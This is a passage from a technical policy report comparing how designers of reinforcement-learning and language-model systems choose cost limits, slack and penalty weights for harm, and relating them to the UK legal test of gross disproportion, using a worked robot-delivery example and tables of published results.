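|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full speed | 0 | 20 | 640 |
| B: slow at crossings | 16 | 0 | 260 |
| C: walking pace near people | 93 | 50 | 40 |
| D: quiet hours only | 251 | 190 | 0 |
| E: switched off | 990 | 920 | 640 |

Policy C is never more than £93,000 short of the best choice, while every other policy could be at least £251,000 short. A cautious company could therefore choose C without knowing how likely each column is. But the choice depends on which futures the company considers. If it adds one in which the harm is a thousand times as large, the same method would lead it to switch the robots off. If extinction is among the possible futures, the worst case would again determine the choice.

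### Larger factors and the safety case

Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour a disproportion factor that rises steeply with the risk, because AI has a "fat tail" of improbable but very grave dangers. That could work for an accident that might kill a thousand people, if its probability were roughly known. It works less well for extinction, because the result depends on differences between probabilities that nobody can tell apart. A factor of 100 would require the £1 billion safeguard even if it reduced the risk by only one in a billion. If it reduced the risk by one in 100 billion, the cost would be about 5,500 times the benefit and the developer could refuse.

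HSE's old guidance also tied the factor to each person's risk, which could make it too low when many people could die together. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction gives everyone on Earth a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. At that level, the boundary of broadly acceptable risk, the factor was only 1 or 2, even though 8,000 deaths would be expected each year. A regulator would have to base the factor on both the number of people who could die together and the risk to each person.

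Feakins and his co-authors instead rely on ALARP as a judgement within a safety case. They want developers to record how they dealt with each hazard, from choosing the training data to withdrawing the model. The courts have always applied ALARP without a formula. They could decide that abandoning a useful model because of a far-fetched danger would be grossly disproportionate, just as they give little weight to accidents an employer could not have foreseen.

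But calling a danger far-fetched is itself a judgement about its probability. Under this proposal the developer makes that judgement first, and a written argument may make a guess look better founded than it is. Ziosi and her co-authors warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. British courts have mostly corrected duty holders' mistakes after an accident. For a catastrophe that might kill everyone, someone independent of the developer would have to check the argument before the model was in use.

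## Cost limits chosen by designers in constrained reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, an AI system has one score for performance, called reward, and another for harm. It learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected harm at or below a fixed limit d, which the designer usually chooses.

The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of an agent and its environment in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The constrained version adds a harm score for each step, and the problem becomes

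maximise V(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

where V(π) is again the expected total reward of policy π, and H(π) is its expected total harm. Researchers call the harm score a "cost" and d the cost limit, so in this field "cost" means harm rather than money.

For the robot company, a limit d of 50 (thousand pounds a year) again leads to policy C. A limit of 60 leads to B, whose expected harm is exactly 60, and a limit of 25 leads to D. The limit caps how much harm may remain but not how much performance the robots lose, which a slack would cap. Lowering d from 60 to 59 loses the company £80,000 of task value, but lowering it further to 30 loses nothing more, because C meets both limits.

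The limit usually applies to average harm. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects that an average does not distinguish rare, severe events from frequent, mild ones. A designer can instead limit the probability that total harm exceeds some level, or the average harm in the worst few per cent of runs.

### How Lagrangian training works

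When a designer subtracts a fixed penalty for harm from the reward, the right penalty is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned its reward but did a great deal of harm, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

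Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They combine the two scores into one:

V(π) − λ × (H(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on harm, and it can't be negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. The system acts under its current policy, and the algorithm records the reward and the harm.
2. The algorithm changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times harm.
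3. The algorithm compares average harm with d and updates the multiplier: new λ = old λ + α × (average harm − d), or zero if that would be negative.

The number α controls how fast λ changes. λ rises while the system exceeds the limit, giving harm more weight, and falls when there is room under the limit, giving reward more weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many systems also learn two "critics", which predict future reward and harm, so that the algorithm can evaluate an action before all its consequences have occurred.

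Suppose the robot company sets d at 50 and α at 0.02, and the robots always adopt whichever of the five policies has the best combined score. At first λ is 0, so they choose A. Its harm of 100 is 50 over the limit, so λ rises to 1. The robots switch to B, which is 10 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.2 a round until it reaches 2.8. At that weight, C's reduction in harm of 30 compared with B counts for 84, more than the 80 of task value it loses, so the robots switch to C. But C is 20 under the limit, so λ drops to 2.4 and they return to B. They then keep repeating two rounds of B and one of C.

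Harm averages exactly 50 over the cycle, although the robots break the limit in two rounds out of three. The company could deploy C, which always meets the limit. It could also run B on two days out of three and C on the third. This schedule would meet a limit on average harm and raise task value from 900 to 953.

Real systems also oscillate. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) explain in *SGPC* that λ falls once a policy meets the limit, so the pursuit of reward can push the policy back over it. They add a second penalty that pulls the policy towards safer actions and does not weaken once the policy meets the limit. Achiam and colleagues found that if the adjustment rate α is too small, λ rises too slowly to enforce the limit, and if α is too large, the system overreacts and becomes too cautious. Their algorithm avoids this by calculating λ from scratch at every update.

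### Where the limit of 25 comes from

Achiam and colleagues used limits of 5, 10, 10, 0.1 and 0.2 in their five experiments and gave no reasons for choosing them. In one experiment, a robot earned 10 points for each apple it collected and received a harm score of 1 for each bomb. The limit of 0.1 allowed it to collect about one bomb in every ten runs. The experiments tested whether the algorithm could hold harm at a chosen level, and many other levels would have worked as well for that test.

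Two years later, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a shared set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the tasks, in which robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. Each step in which a robot does something unsafe adds 1 to its harm score, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. In all the constrained experiments d was 25, so on average a robot could do something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps.

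Ray and his co-authors called the cost limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that someone chooses before training. They left it out of the software because they thought the system's designer should choose it. They gave no reason for choosing 25 and didn't present it as a safety standard.

Later researchers have treated a cost limit of 25 as part of the benchmark. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "native cost limit" of Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Liu and colleagues use it as their default.

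The same cost limit can reduce performance by very different amounts. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, robots trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO, a common training algorithm, earned on average 24% of the reward that ordinary PPO earned. They earned 35% on the nine tasks with fewer hazards and 13% on the nine with more. The four-legged robot earned almost nothing, although it had learned to move well without a limit. Ray and colleagues concluded that the algorithms struggled to learn safe walking and that better ones were needed. The lost reward is therefore partly due to the training methods of 2019, and not only to the safety requirement itself.

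### Safe RLHF and language models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a harm limit to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings. They asked workers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 kinds of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime. They used these judgements to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. A harm score of zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

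Dai and his co-authors first required every answer to score zero or below. They couldn't guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead. The average can meet the limit even when some answers are dangerous, because the negative scores of safe answers offset the positive scores of dangerous ones. If nine answers score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero.

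"Safe RLHF" describes training a model in three rounds, with a cost limit of 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. The paper gives no reason for choosing −3, though a limit below zero makes sense when it applies to an average. In the paper's tests, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The original was a fairly weak model without this kind of training, so it had room to improve in both safety and helpfulness.

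Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Very low or very high penalties improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF. But the researchers didn't compare different limits under otherwise equal conditions. The three rounds also differed in their data and other settings, so they don't show how much helpfulness the model lost because the limit was −3 rather than 0.

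Including a limit in the training objective also doesn't guarantee that the finished model will stay within it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for providing no formal assurance of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

### Limits in papers from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers justify their limits. *SB-TRPO* (2025), on simulated robots, sets the limit at zero to aim for "almost-sure safety". The robots' harm scores can't be negative, so their average can be zero only if harm has a probability of zero. A limit of zero is much weaker in Safe RLHF, where negative scores can offset positive ones.

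*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) sets higher limits for harder tasks: 5 for robots that must run without speeding and 40 for robots that must press buttons without hitting obstacles. *OmniPiano* (2026) trains robot hands to play the piano and compares four limits on motor power. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) sets separate limits for two kinds of danger, 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars.

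Among papers on language models, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets the limit at zero "for simplicity". *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called LARA, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes several answers, and LARA calculates the weight on harm that makes the chosen answers just meet a given limit.

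| Work | What counts as harm | Limit | Reason given | Limits compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Steps in which a robot speeds or enters a hazard | 25 | Default setting | 5, 15 and 25 on four tasks |
| *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | A robot's unsafe steps | 25 | The benchmark's "native" limit | 25 |
| *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* | Entering hazards; hitting pillars | 25; 20 | Stated as the experiment's setting | One for each danger |
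| Li and colleagues | Speeding and collisions by robots and cars | 5 to 40 for robots, 0.1 for cars | Difficulty of the robot tasks | 10, 15, 18 and 20 on one task |
| *SB-TRPO* | A robot's unsafe steps | 0 | Almost-sure safety | 0 |
| *OmniPiano* | Motor power in robot hands | 4.32 to 144 | To test the effect of the limit | 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* | Harmfulness of a model's answers | 0 | Simplicity | 0 |
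| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | Harmfulness of a model's answers | A preset threshold | Treated as an input | One limit, many weights on harm |

None of the reasons in the table is based on how badly a given amount of harm would hurt people or what the affected people would accept. *SB-TRPO* comes closest, because a goal of zero harm needs no further explanation. Most of the experiments are simulations in which nobody gets hurt, so their designers had little reason to consider these questions.

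### How reward changed with the limit

Liu and colleagues report reward and harm at three limits. In one of their tasks, a simple robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The next table shows the average reward for three training methods, with the average harm in brackets. TD3-Lag is an ordinary Lagrangian method, and the other two include the researchers' extra penalty.

| Training method | Limit of 25 | Limit of 15 | Limit of 5 |
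|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TD3-Lag | 23.5 (24.1) | 23.9 (15.8) | 22.7 (4.1) |
| TD3-SGPC | 23.3 (9.6) | 22.7 (6.3) | 22.1 (3.0) |
| SAC-SGPC | 25.6 (12.6) | 19.4 (4.1) | 18.7 (1.8) |

With TD3-Lag, lowering the limit from 25 to 5 cut harm by 83% and reward by only 3%. With SAC-SGPC, the same change cut reward by 27%, but results varied widely at the lower limits, so a few failed training runs may explain much of the drop. On the task with a simulated walking robot, the same change cut SAC-SGPC's reward by about 8%.

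In some cases the limit made no visible difference. Under a limit of 25, SAC-SGPC trained two running robots whose average harm was 0.0 and whose rewards were among the highest in the comparison. They would also have met a limit of 5. In other cases the training method failed to meet the limit. On a hopping task with a limit of 5, TD3-Lag's average harm was 390.

*OmniPiano* reports that the hands trained with CPO, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, earned less reward and played less accurately under the two stricter cost limits than under the two looser ones. With another algorithm, CUP, playing was least accurate under the loosest limit. Neither algorithm met the strictest limit by the end of training, and each result comes from only three training runs.

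In a task where a robot had to reach a goal, Li and colleagues lowered the cost limit from 20 to 18, 15 and 10, but only for a competing method that underestimates harm. The robots did less harm, but that method balanced reward and safety less well than their own.

For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* varies the weight on harm instead of the limit. The chosen answers broke the limit when the weight was lower than the one calculated by the paper's method, LARA. Higher weights kept the answers within the limit but made them less helpful, a loss the paper calls "unnecessary". The loss is unnecessary only if the limit is right. Under the gross disproportion test, a developer already within a limit would still have to reduce harm further if that required giving up only a little helpfulness.

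### The designer's case

Designers can defend choosing the limit themselves, because researchers comparing two training methods have to hold harm at the same level for both. Otherwise, the method that causes more harm may look better. A common limit makes this possible, even if nobody can show that 25 is better than 20. Safety Gym's rules rank every system that breaks the limit below every system that meets it, so a high reward can't make up for excess harm.

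A limit is also easier for outsiders to understand than a penalty. A limit of at most 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 specifies behaviour that an inspector can count, but the effect of a penalty of 5 is clear only after someone has trained the system and watched it. Ray and colleagues add that the same limit on hitting people makes sense whatever a robot is building, whereas a penalty has to be weighed against the rewards of each new task.

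The strongest reply to the charge that engineers are making moral decisions is that the methods work with any limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its method on a language model, calls the limit, d, a "user-specified safety threshold". On this view, engineers provide a setting, and a hospital, regulator or customer can choose its value. Until one of them does, the developer has to enter some number, and the developer knows best what the harm score measures and what the system can achieve.

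The argument about comparison is sound, but it supports a limit of 25 only as a testing standard, and researchers don't apply even that consistently. On the same running tasks in Safety Gymnasium, Li and colleagues use a limit of 5 and Liu and colleagues use 25. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark for robots, describes its limit as a way to "modulate the task difficulty". Adjusting difficulty is a good reason to change the limit in a test, but it doesn't justify allowing more harm on a street. A company that set a delivery robot's limit to 25 because a benchmark did would be using the number for a purpose the benchmark's designers never claimed.

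The mathematics allows others to set the limit, but in practice they need to know how each limit would affect performance. Only three of the eight papers in the table compare several limits, and Li and colleagues do so for only one task. If Liu and colleagues had reported results only for the default limit, a customer couldn't have known that a limit of 5 might reduce the reward by just 3%.

Customers also need a limit they can interpret. In Safe RLHF, −3 is a score from a neural network, and a regulator couldn't tell whether it is strict. The share of harmful answers, 2.45%, is much easier to judge. A regulator could set a maximum share, and the developer could then search for a training limit that meets it.

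Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm further does not make a system meaningfully safer. This may be true of motor power, if a motor overheats only above a certain level, but it is less plausible for collisions, since 10 collisions are better than 25.

There is good reason to consult the developer, because a designer who has trained a robot to press buttons under several limits knows how much reward each one takes away, while an outsider would have to guess. But Li and colleagues' rule permits the most harm where harm is hardest to avoid. British law also considers how difficult a precaution is, but it weighs that difficulty against the risk to people, which a rule based on task difficulty alone leaves out.

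Li and colleagues propose a method that lets people other than the designers set the limit. These people label whole runs as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm infers from the labels both what counts as harm and how much is acceptable. In the robot experiments, though, a run counted as safe if its harm was within a limit the researchers had already chosen. The experiments therefore test whether an algorithm can recover a limit from labels. Real pedestrians might label runs in ways that imply a different limit, or they might disagree with one another.

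## Slack and thresholds in multi-objective reinforcement learning

A designer who sets a cost limit usually learns only after training how much performance the system has lost. Some researchers instead decide in advance how much loss is acceptable. They rank the system's goals rather than adding them up, and let the system give up a little of the first goal to do better on the second. They call the ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter.

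A strict ranking leads to extremes. If the robot company ranks deliveries above safety, its robots must follow policy A (full speed), because only A has the highest task value, 1,000. If it ranks safety first, the robots must stay switched off (E). Slack makes the ranking less rigid. With a slack of δ, the rule is

minimise H(π) subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ

where V* is the highest task value that any policy achieves. The company discards every policy that falls more than δ short of the best, then chooses the least harmful of the rest.

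| Slack | Lowest task value allowed | Policies that qualify | Policy chosen |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | A | A: full speed |
| 5% | 950 | A, B | B: slow at crossings |
| 10% | 900 | A, B, C | C: walking pace near people |
| 30% | 700 | A, B, C, D | D: quiet hours only |

The company knows in advance that a slack of 10% will cost it at most £100,000 a year. It still has to say which policies do more harm, which may mean comparing bruises with broken windows, but it doesn't have to compare the value of an injury with that of a parcel.

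### How a system uses its slack

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) adds slack because a strict ranking rules out sensible trades, such as accepting a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. Its example is a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a driver elsewhere. The car's first goal is a short journey if the driver is alert, and less manual driving if the driver is tired. The example allows 10 seconds of slack in the expected journey time. On a map of part of Boston, the system chose a direct route for an alert driver and a longer, self-driving route for a tired one.

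A car makes many decisions on each journey, and small losses add up. The algorithm therefore divides the slack among them. At each junction, it keeps only the options whose expected value is within η of the best one, where

η = (1 − γ) × δ

γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Even if every decision loses the full η, the total loss is η + γη + γ²η + … = η ÷ (1 − γ) = δ.

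Because of this guarantee, the method can give up less performance than the slack allows. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a slack of 10 seconds, each decision may lose only half a second. The car would therefore reject a four-second detour, even if it made no other detour and stayed well within the total slack. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax the rule.

Slack can also select policies that a weighted sum never would. Suppose the robot company adds a policy F, with a task value of 930 and expected harm of 50, and must run a single policy all year. F is on the Pareto front, and a slack of 7% selects it. But if the company instead subtracts harm times a weight from task value, F beats B only when the weight is above 5 and beats C only when it is below 1.5, so no weight selects F. Wray and colleagues similarly prove that when the ranking changes with the situation, as in the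 car, sometimes no single set of weights produces the policy that the ranking requires.

### Targets, thresholds and penalties

Instead of slack, a designer can set a target beyond which extra performance doesn't count. With a target of 900, policies A, B and C all count as 900, so the robot company chooses C because it does the least harm. A slack of 10% gives the same result when the best policy has a task value of 1,000. But if faster motors raise A's task value to 1,200 and leave the other policies unchanged, a slack of 10% requires a task value of at least 1,080. Only A meets that requirement, so the fleet's expected harm rises from 30 to 100. With a target of 900, the company would still choose C. A company that keeps the same percentage of slack as its technology improves may therefore do more harm.

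A designer can put the threshold on harm instead. The system must first bring harm down to the threshold and then earn as much reward as it can. With a threshold of 50, the robots follow C, as they would under a cost limit of 50.

A third method subtracts a penalty for changing the surroundings. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), the reward for each state is

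task reward − λ × distance from a baseline state

The baseline might be the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The designer doesn't have to list everything the robot could break, but a simple version of the penalty also penalises useful changes. The robot's behaviour depends on the baseline and the measure of distance as well as on λ.

### Dirty rugs and splashed pedestrians

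In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used slack to reduce harm that a system's designer had overlooked. They expanded the work in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), with two simulated environments on 15-by-15 grids.

In one environment, a robot has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible, but pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug. Each move takes one unit of time, and each move that does damage brings a penalty of 5 or 10, depending on the surface. In the other, a car takes one unit of time per move at high speed and two at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed brings a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The car can avoid every splash by slowing down, which adds one unit of time per puddle.

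The systems learned about the penalties from simulated human feedback or by exploring, then planned again with the task ranked first and side effects second. To find the smallest slack that would avoid all side effects, the researchers calculated the best result for the task twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones. The difference was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. In some of the box problems, the robot couldn't reach the goal without doing damage, however large the slack, and the researchers used 15% there too.

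They also tried slacks between 40% and 100% of the calculated value. If that value was 15% of the task's cost, the slacks ranged from 6% to 15%. The penalties tended to fall as the slack grew, while the average cost of the task changed only slightly. Where damage was unavoidable, changing the robot's plan helped much less.

For comparison, they tested a weighted penalty with λ = 0.8, the best value they found between 0.1 and 0.9. It performed poorly when the system had learned the penalties from feedback. With perfect information about the penalties, it sometimes did about as well as the best possible policy, so its poor performance was partly due to errors in the learned penalties.

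Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that their method will use up all its slack for even a very small reduction in harm. In their example, a slack of 25% leaves an expected penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% reduces it to zero. With the larger slack, the system would give up the extra 25% of its performance to avoid those 3 points, even if no one thought that worthwhile.

They also tried changing the robot's surroundings instead of its policy, for example by removing the rug. This can prevent damage that the robot couldn't otherwise avoid. The person in charge chooses the change for which the reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change is largest, which is a simple form of proportionality.

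Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues later extended slack to teams of robots whose side effects depend on one another. For example, three robots parked on a pavement could block a wheelchair even if one alone would be harmless.

The 2022 experiments covered only side effects that were "undesirable, but not safety-critical". They are good evidence that a small slack can prevent a lot of minor damage in simple simulations, but not that slack is a suitable rule for collisions with people.

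### Bottles, boxes and doors

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, trained systems to do a task while changing their surroundings as little as possible. The impact score depends on the change in the state of the surroundings at each step. A robot that opens a door loses a point and regains it by closing the door.

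*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) describes and reuses four environments from earlier work. In one of these, Doors, a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each move. It needs six moves if it leaves the doors open, eight if it closes them behind it and ten if it takes a corridor around them. Closing the doors therefore lowers its reward from 44 to 42, about 5%.

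In Sokoban, the robot has to push a box out of its way. The quick way traps the box in a corner permanently, while the slower way can be undone. In the two Bottles environments, the robot delivers bottles and may drop one when it carries two. Dropped bottles break in one version, but in the other the robot can pick them up again.

The researchers evaluated each robot with a score hidden from it during training. This score is the task reward minus 10 points for leaving a door open, 25 for each wall touching the box at the end, and 50 for each bottle left on the ground.

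Smith and his co-authors compared Vamplew and colleagues' method, which sets a threshold on impact, with a plain sum of task reward and impact. They also multiplied the impact score by different factors, which changes the weight on impact in the plain sum. In the threshold method, reducing the score is equivalent to loosening the threshold, and increasing it is equivalent to tightening the threshold. The table shows average scores over 5,000 training runs, where higher is better.

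| Environment | Threshold 10 times looser | Original threshold | Threshold 100 times stricter | Sum, weight 1 | Sum, weight 10 | Sum, weight 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.41 | 1.81 | −0.48 | 1.48 | 5.61 | 6.05 |
| Doors | −0.63 | 3.87 | 2.82 | −0.47 | 5.75 | 3.95 |
| Sokoban | −14.95 | 10.76 | 10.49 | −14.97 | −14.95 | 10.86 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.72 | 27.09 | 14.60 | 28.76 | 28.72 | 27.42 |

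In Sokoban, the original threshold improved the score by about 26 points over a plain sum with a weight of 1. In Unbreakable Bottles, it lowered the score by about 1.7 points because the robot was careful about spills it could have cleaned up. Making the threshold 100 times stricter nearly halved the score in Unbreakable Bottles and did not improve it in Sokoban.

The plain sum with a weight of 100 scored slightly higher than the original threshold in Doors, Sokoban and Unbreakable Bottles, and much higher in Breakable Bottles. So a weighted penalty can work as well as a threshold if someone finds the right weight. The right weight is hard to find, since a weight of 10 was best in Doors but failed in Sokoban.

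According to Smith and colleagues, the threshold method performed as well as possible on all four tasks after training. However, Vamplew and colleagues had found that during training a robot sometimes stopped doing anything useful when it was too likely to cross the threshold. Smith and colleagues instead propose a curve that weights losses more heavily as they grow. A gain of 3 counts as about 1.4, while a loss of 3 counts as about −19. Their method scored higher than the threshold method during training in three of the environments, but much lower in Sokoban.

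### Ranking safety first

Saisubramanian and colleagues ranked the task above side effects. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues suggest ranking safety above performance. They argue that an advantage over setting a limit on expected harm is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the system can be. Suppose the robots must deliver some parcels, so that D is the safest policy available. A limit of 5 would be impossible to meet, because D's expected harm is 10. With a ranking, the company would choose D without having to guess that number.

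Skalse and colleagues proved that their algorithms find the best policy under a ranking if certain conditions hold. For one family, the system must keep trying every action in every state, and the tolerance τ must be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Designers usually can't know that difference beforehand. With a larger tolerance, the eventual loss on the first goal is still at most τ ÷ (1 − γ), by the same sum as in the car example.

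Another family of algorithms uses a small tolerance, τ, for a technical reason. The system improves its score on the first goal, then works on the second while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the first score within τ of the level it had reached. Without the tolerance, the mathematics behind the multiplier may not hold. The researchers shrink τ towards zero during training, so it doesn't express a judgement about how much safety to give up. The finished policy is as safe as possible, but the algorithms don't guarantee safety during training, so a company would have to train its robots in a simulator or behind a fence.

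### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*SPA* (2025), which deals with language models, also ranks harmlessness above helpfulness. It finds that fully maximising harmlessness before helpfulness is infeasible, so it approximates the ranking by training the model on pairs of answers. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) design training environments in which safety always has priority. In both cases the researchers build the ranking into the method, and the system's users don't choose it.

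*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses thresholds on harmlessness scores from a separate model. It finds that about 90% of answers scoring above −12 are harmless, according to GPT-4, and concludes that reaching a threshold is often enough and that a higher score may add little. Unlike the limit of −3 in Safe RLHF, this threshold corresponds to a share of harmless answers, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable for roughly one in ten answers above it to be harmful.

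Several papers from 2026 give each goal a weight. In the formula in *Meta-Aligner* (2026), the weights add up to 1. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, three extra points of helpfulness make up for seven lost points of harmlessness. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) raises one weight in steps from 0.1 to 0.9 while lowering the other from 0.9 to 0.1, and reports that answers become more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rises.

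These papers generally say that the user chooses the trade-off. *Beyond Compromise* refers to "user-defined preference priorities". *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that existing methods distort "user-specified preferences", and uses Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models to test a method meant to respect them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee and Cho, 2026) trains a single model to supply any point on the Pareto front because "different users want different trade-offs".

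However, "user" can mean different people. Chen and colleagues apply the weights during training, so the user is whoever trains the model. Lee and Cho put the weights in the model's prompt, so a developer could let each customer set them.

### Choosing from a displayed Pareto front

Supporters of letting users choose want the software to calculate and display the Pareto front, so that a person can pick a policy from it. People often can't say in advance how many points of speed a point of safety is worth, but they may recognise a good compromise when they see one. A manager who looked at the robot company's five policies might notice that moving from A to B gains a lot on one objective and loses little on the other. She would miss this if an engineer had already fixed the weights.

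A real Pareto front may contain thousands of options, so researchers have developed ways to narrow them down:

- **Comparisons.** *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns what people want from their choices between options. It assumes that the choices are consistent, so that someone who prefers B to C and C to D also prefers B to D. The paper concedes that this may not hold in practice.
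- **Bounds.** Chen (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, lets people state limits that they insist on and limits that they would merely like to meet. The software refines these limits as it shows them more options, and looks for good ones they may have overlooked. One test used real plans for treating cervical cancer with internal radiation.
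- **Conversation.** *ParetoChat* (2026) lets people ask a chatbot for solutions "between" or "around" earlier ones. One of its tests was to assign orders to couriers. In simulations, people had to choose between less effort and better solutions, and the results were less consistent for large problems and for preferences that don't follow a straight line.

The weakness with such preferences matters for safety because they include minding the tenth injury more than the first and refusing to accept any deaths. The displayed front can also mislead users. Lee and Cho find that existing methods under-train some of its regions, so a user may reject a cautious option because the model performs worse there than it could.

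Even a user with an accurate display and clear preferences may be choosing how much harm somebody else bears. In the driving experiment, the car's owner gets a faster journey while the pedestrian gets wet. Yet Saisubramanian and colleagues write that the slack typically depends on the user's preferences and tolerance for side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) goes further, stating that if users learn that a system has unavoidable side effects and accept it anyway, "we cannot say that there is a value alignment problem", though the pedestrian could reasonably disagree.

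The argument for user choice is much stronger when the same person gets the benefit and bears the harm. A cancer patient who accepts a higher risk of side effects for a better chance of a cure is weighing her own interests against each other. A chatbot user who turns harmlessness down to 0.1 may only want blunter jokes, or he may want help harming his neighbour, who can't change the setting.

Some researchers include other people in the measure of harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) objects that earlier methods rewarded a system for preserving its own ability to complete tasks, and proposes counting effects on others explicitly. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by how they change what others can do. With such measures, the pedestrian's loss would appear on the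 display, but the driver would still decide how much it mattered. Removing the most harmful options before the user sees the front is a stronger protection, but it requires someone with the authority to remove them.

### Slack limits the loss, and a cost limit limits the harm

A slack of 10% and a cost limit of 50 both lead the robot company to C, but their effects differ greatly if the harm turns out to be larger or smaller than the company thought. The next table assumes that the company measures the new level of harm correctly and chooses again.

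| True harm | Slack of 10% | Cost limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | C: loses 100, harm of 3 | A: loses nothing, harm of 10 |
| As estimated | C: loses 100, harm of 30 | C: loses 100, harm of 30 |
| Ten times the estimate | C: loses 100, harm of 300 | E: loses 1,000, no harm |

Slack limits the company's loss of task value to £100,000 but doesn't limit the remaining harm. If every policy within 10% of the best is dangerous, the rule selects the least dangerous of them and the company still deploys the robots. A cost limit keeps harm to £50,000 or less, but the company may have to give up the whole value of the fleet to meet it. Slack can also be too strict. When the harm is a tenth of the estimate, the company gives up £100,000 to avoid £7,000 of harm.

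*Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a proof that a problem with cost limits can be rewritten as a series of ranked problems with slack. But a designer must know the Pareto front to find the slack that matches a given cost limit, and that slack no longer matches when the front changes.

A company could adopt both rules to protect the public and its own business, but this works only if some policy satisfies both. With a slack of 10% and a cost limit of 25, C does too much harm and D loses too much value, so the company would have to relax one of the limits or develop a better robot.

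## What disproportion factor a designer's tolerance implies

A robot company that allows a slack of 10% can't tell from that number whether it meets a disproportion factor of 3. The Lagrange multiplier connects the two by measuring how much performance the system loses per unit of harm removed at the point where the designer stops. When both amounts are in pounds, the multiplier is a ratio of cost to benefit. Researchers have long described the multiplier as a price, but treating that price as a disproportion factor is this report's own analysis and has no legal standing.

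### Deriving the factor

Let V*(d) be the highest task value that any policy achieves with expected harm of at most d. If the designer changes the limit slightly, then

λ = change in V*(d) ÷ change in d

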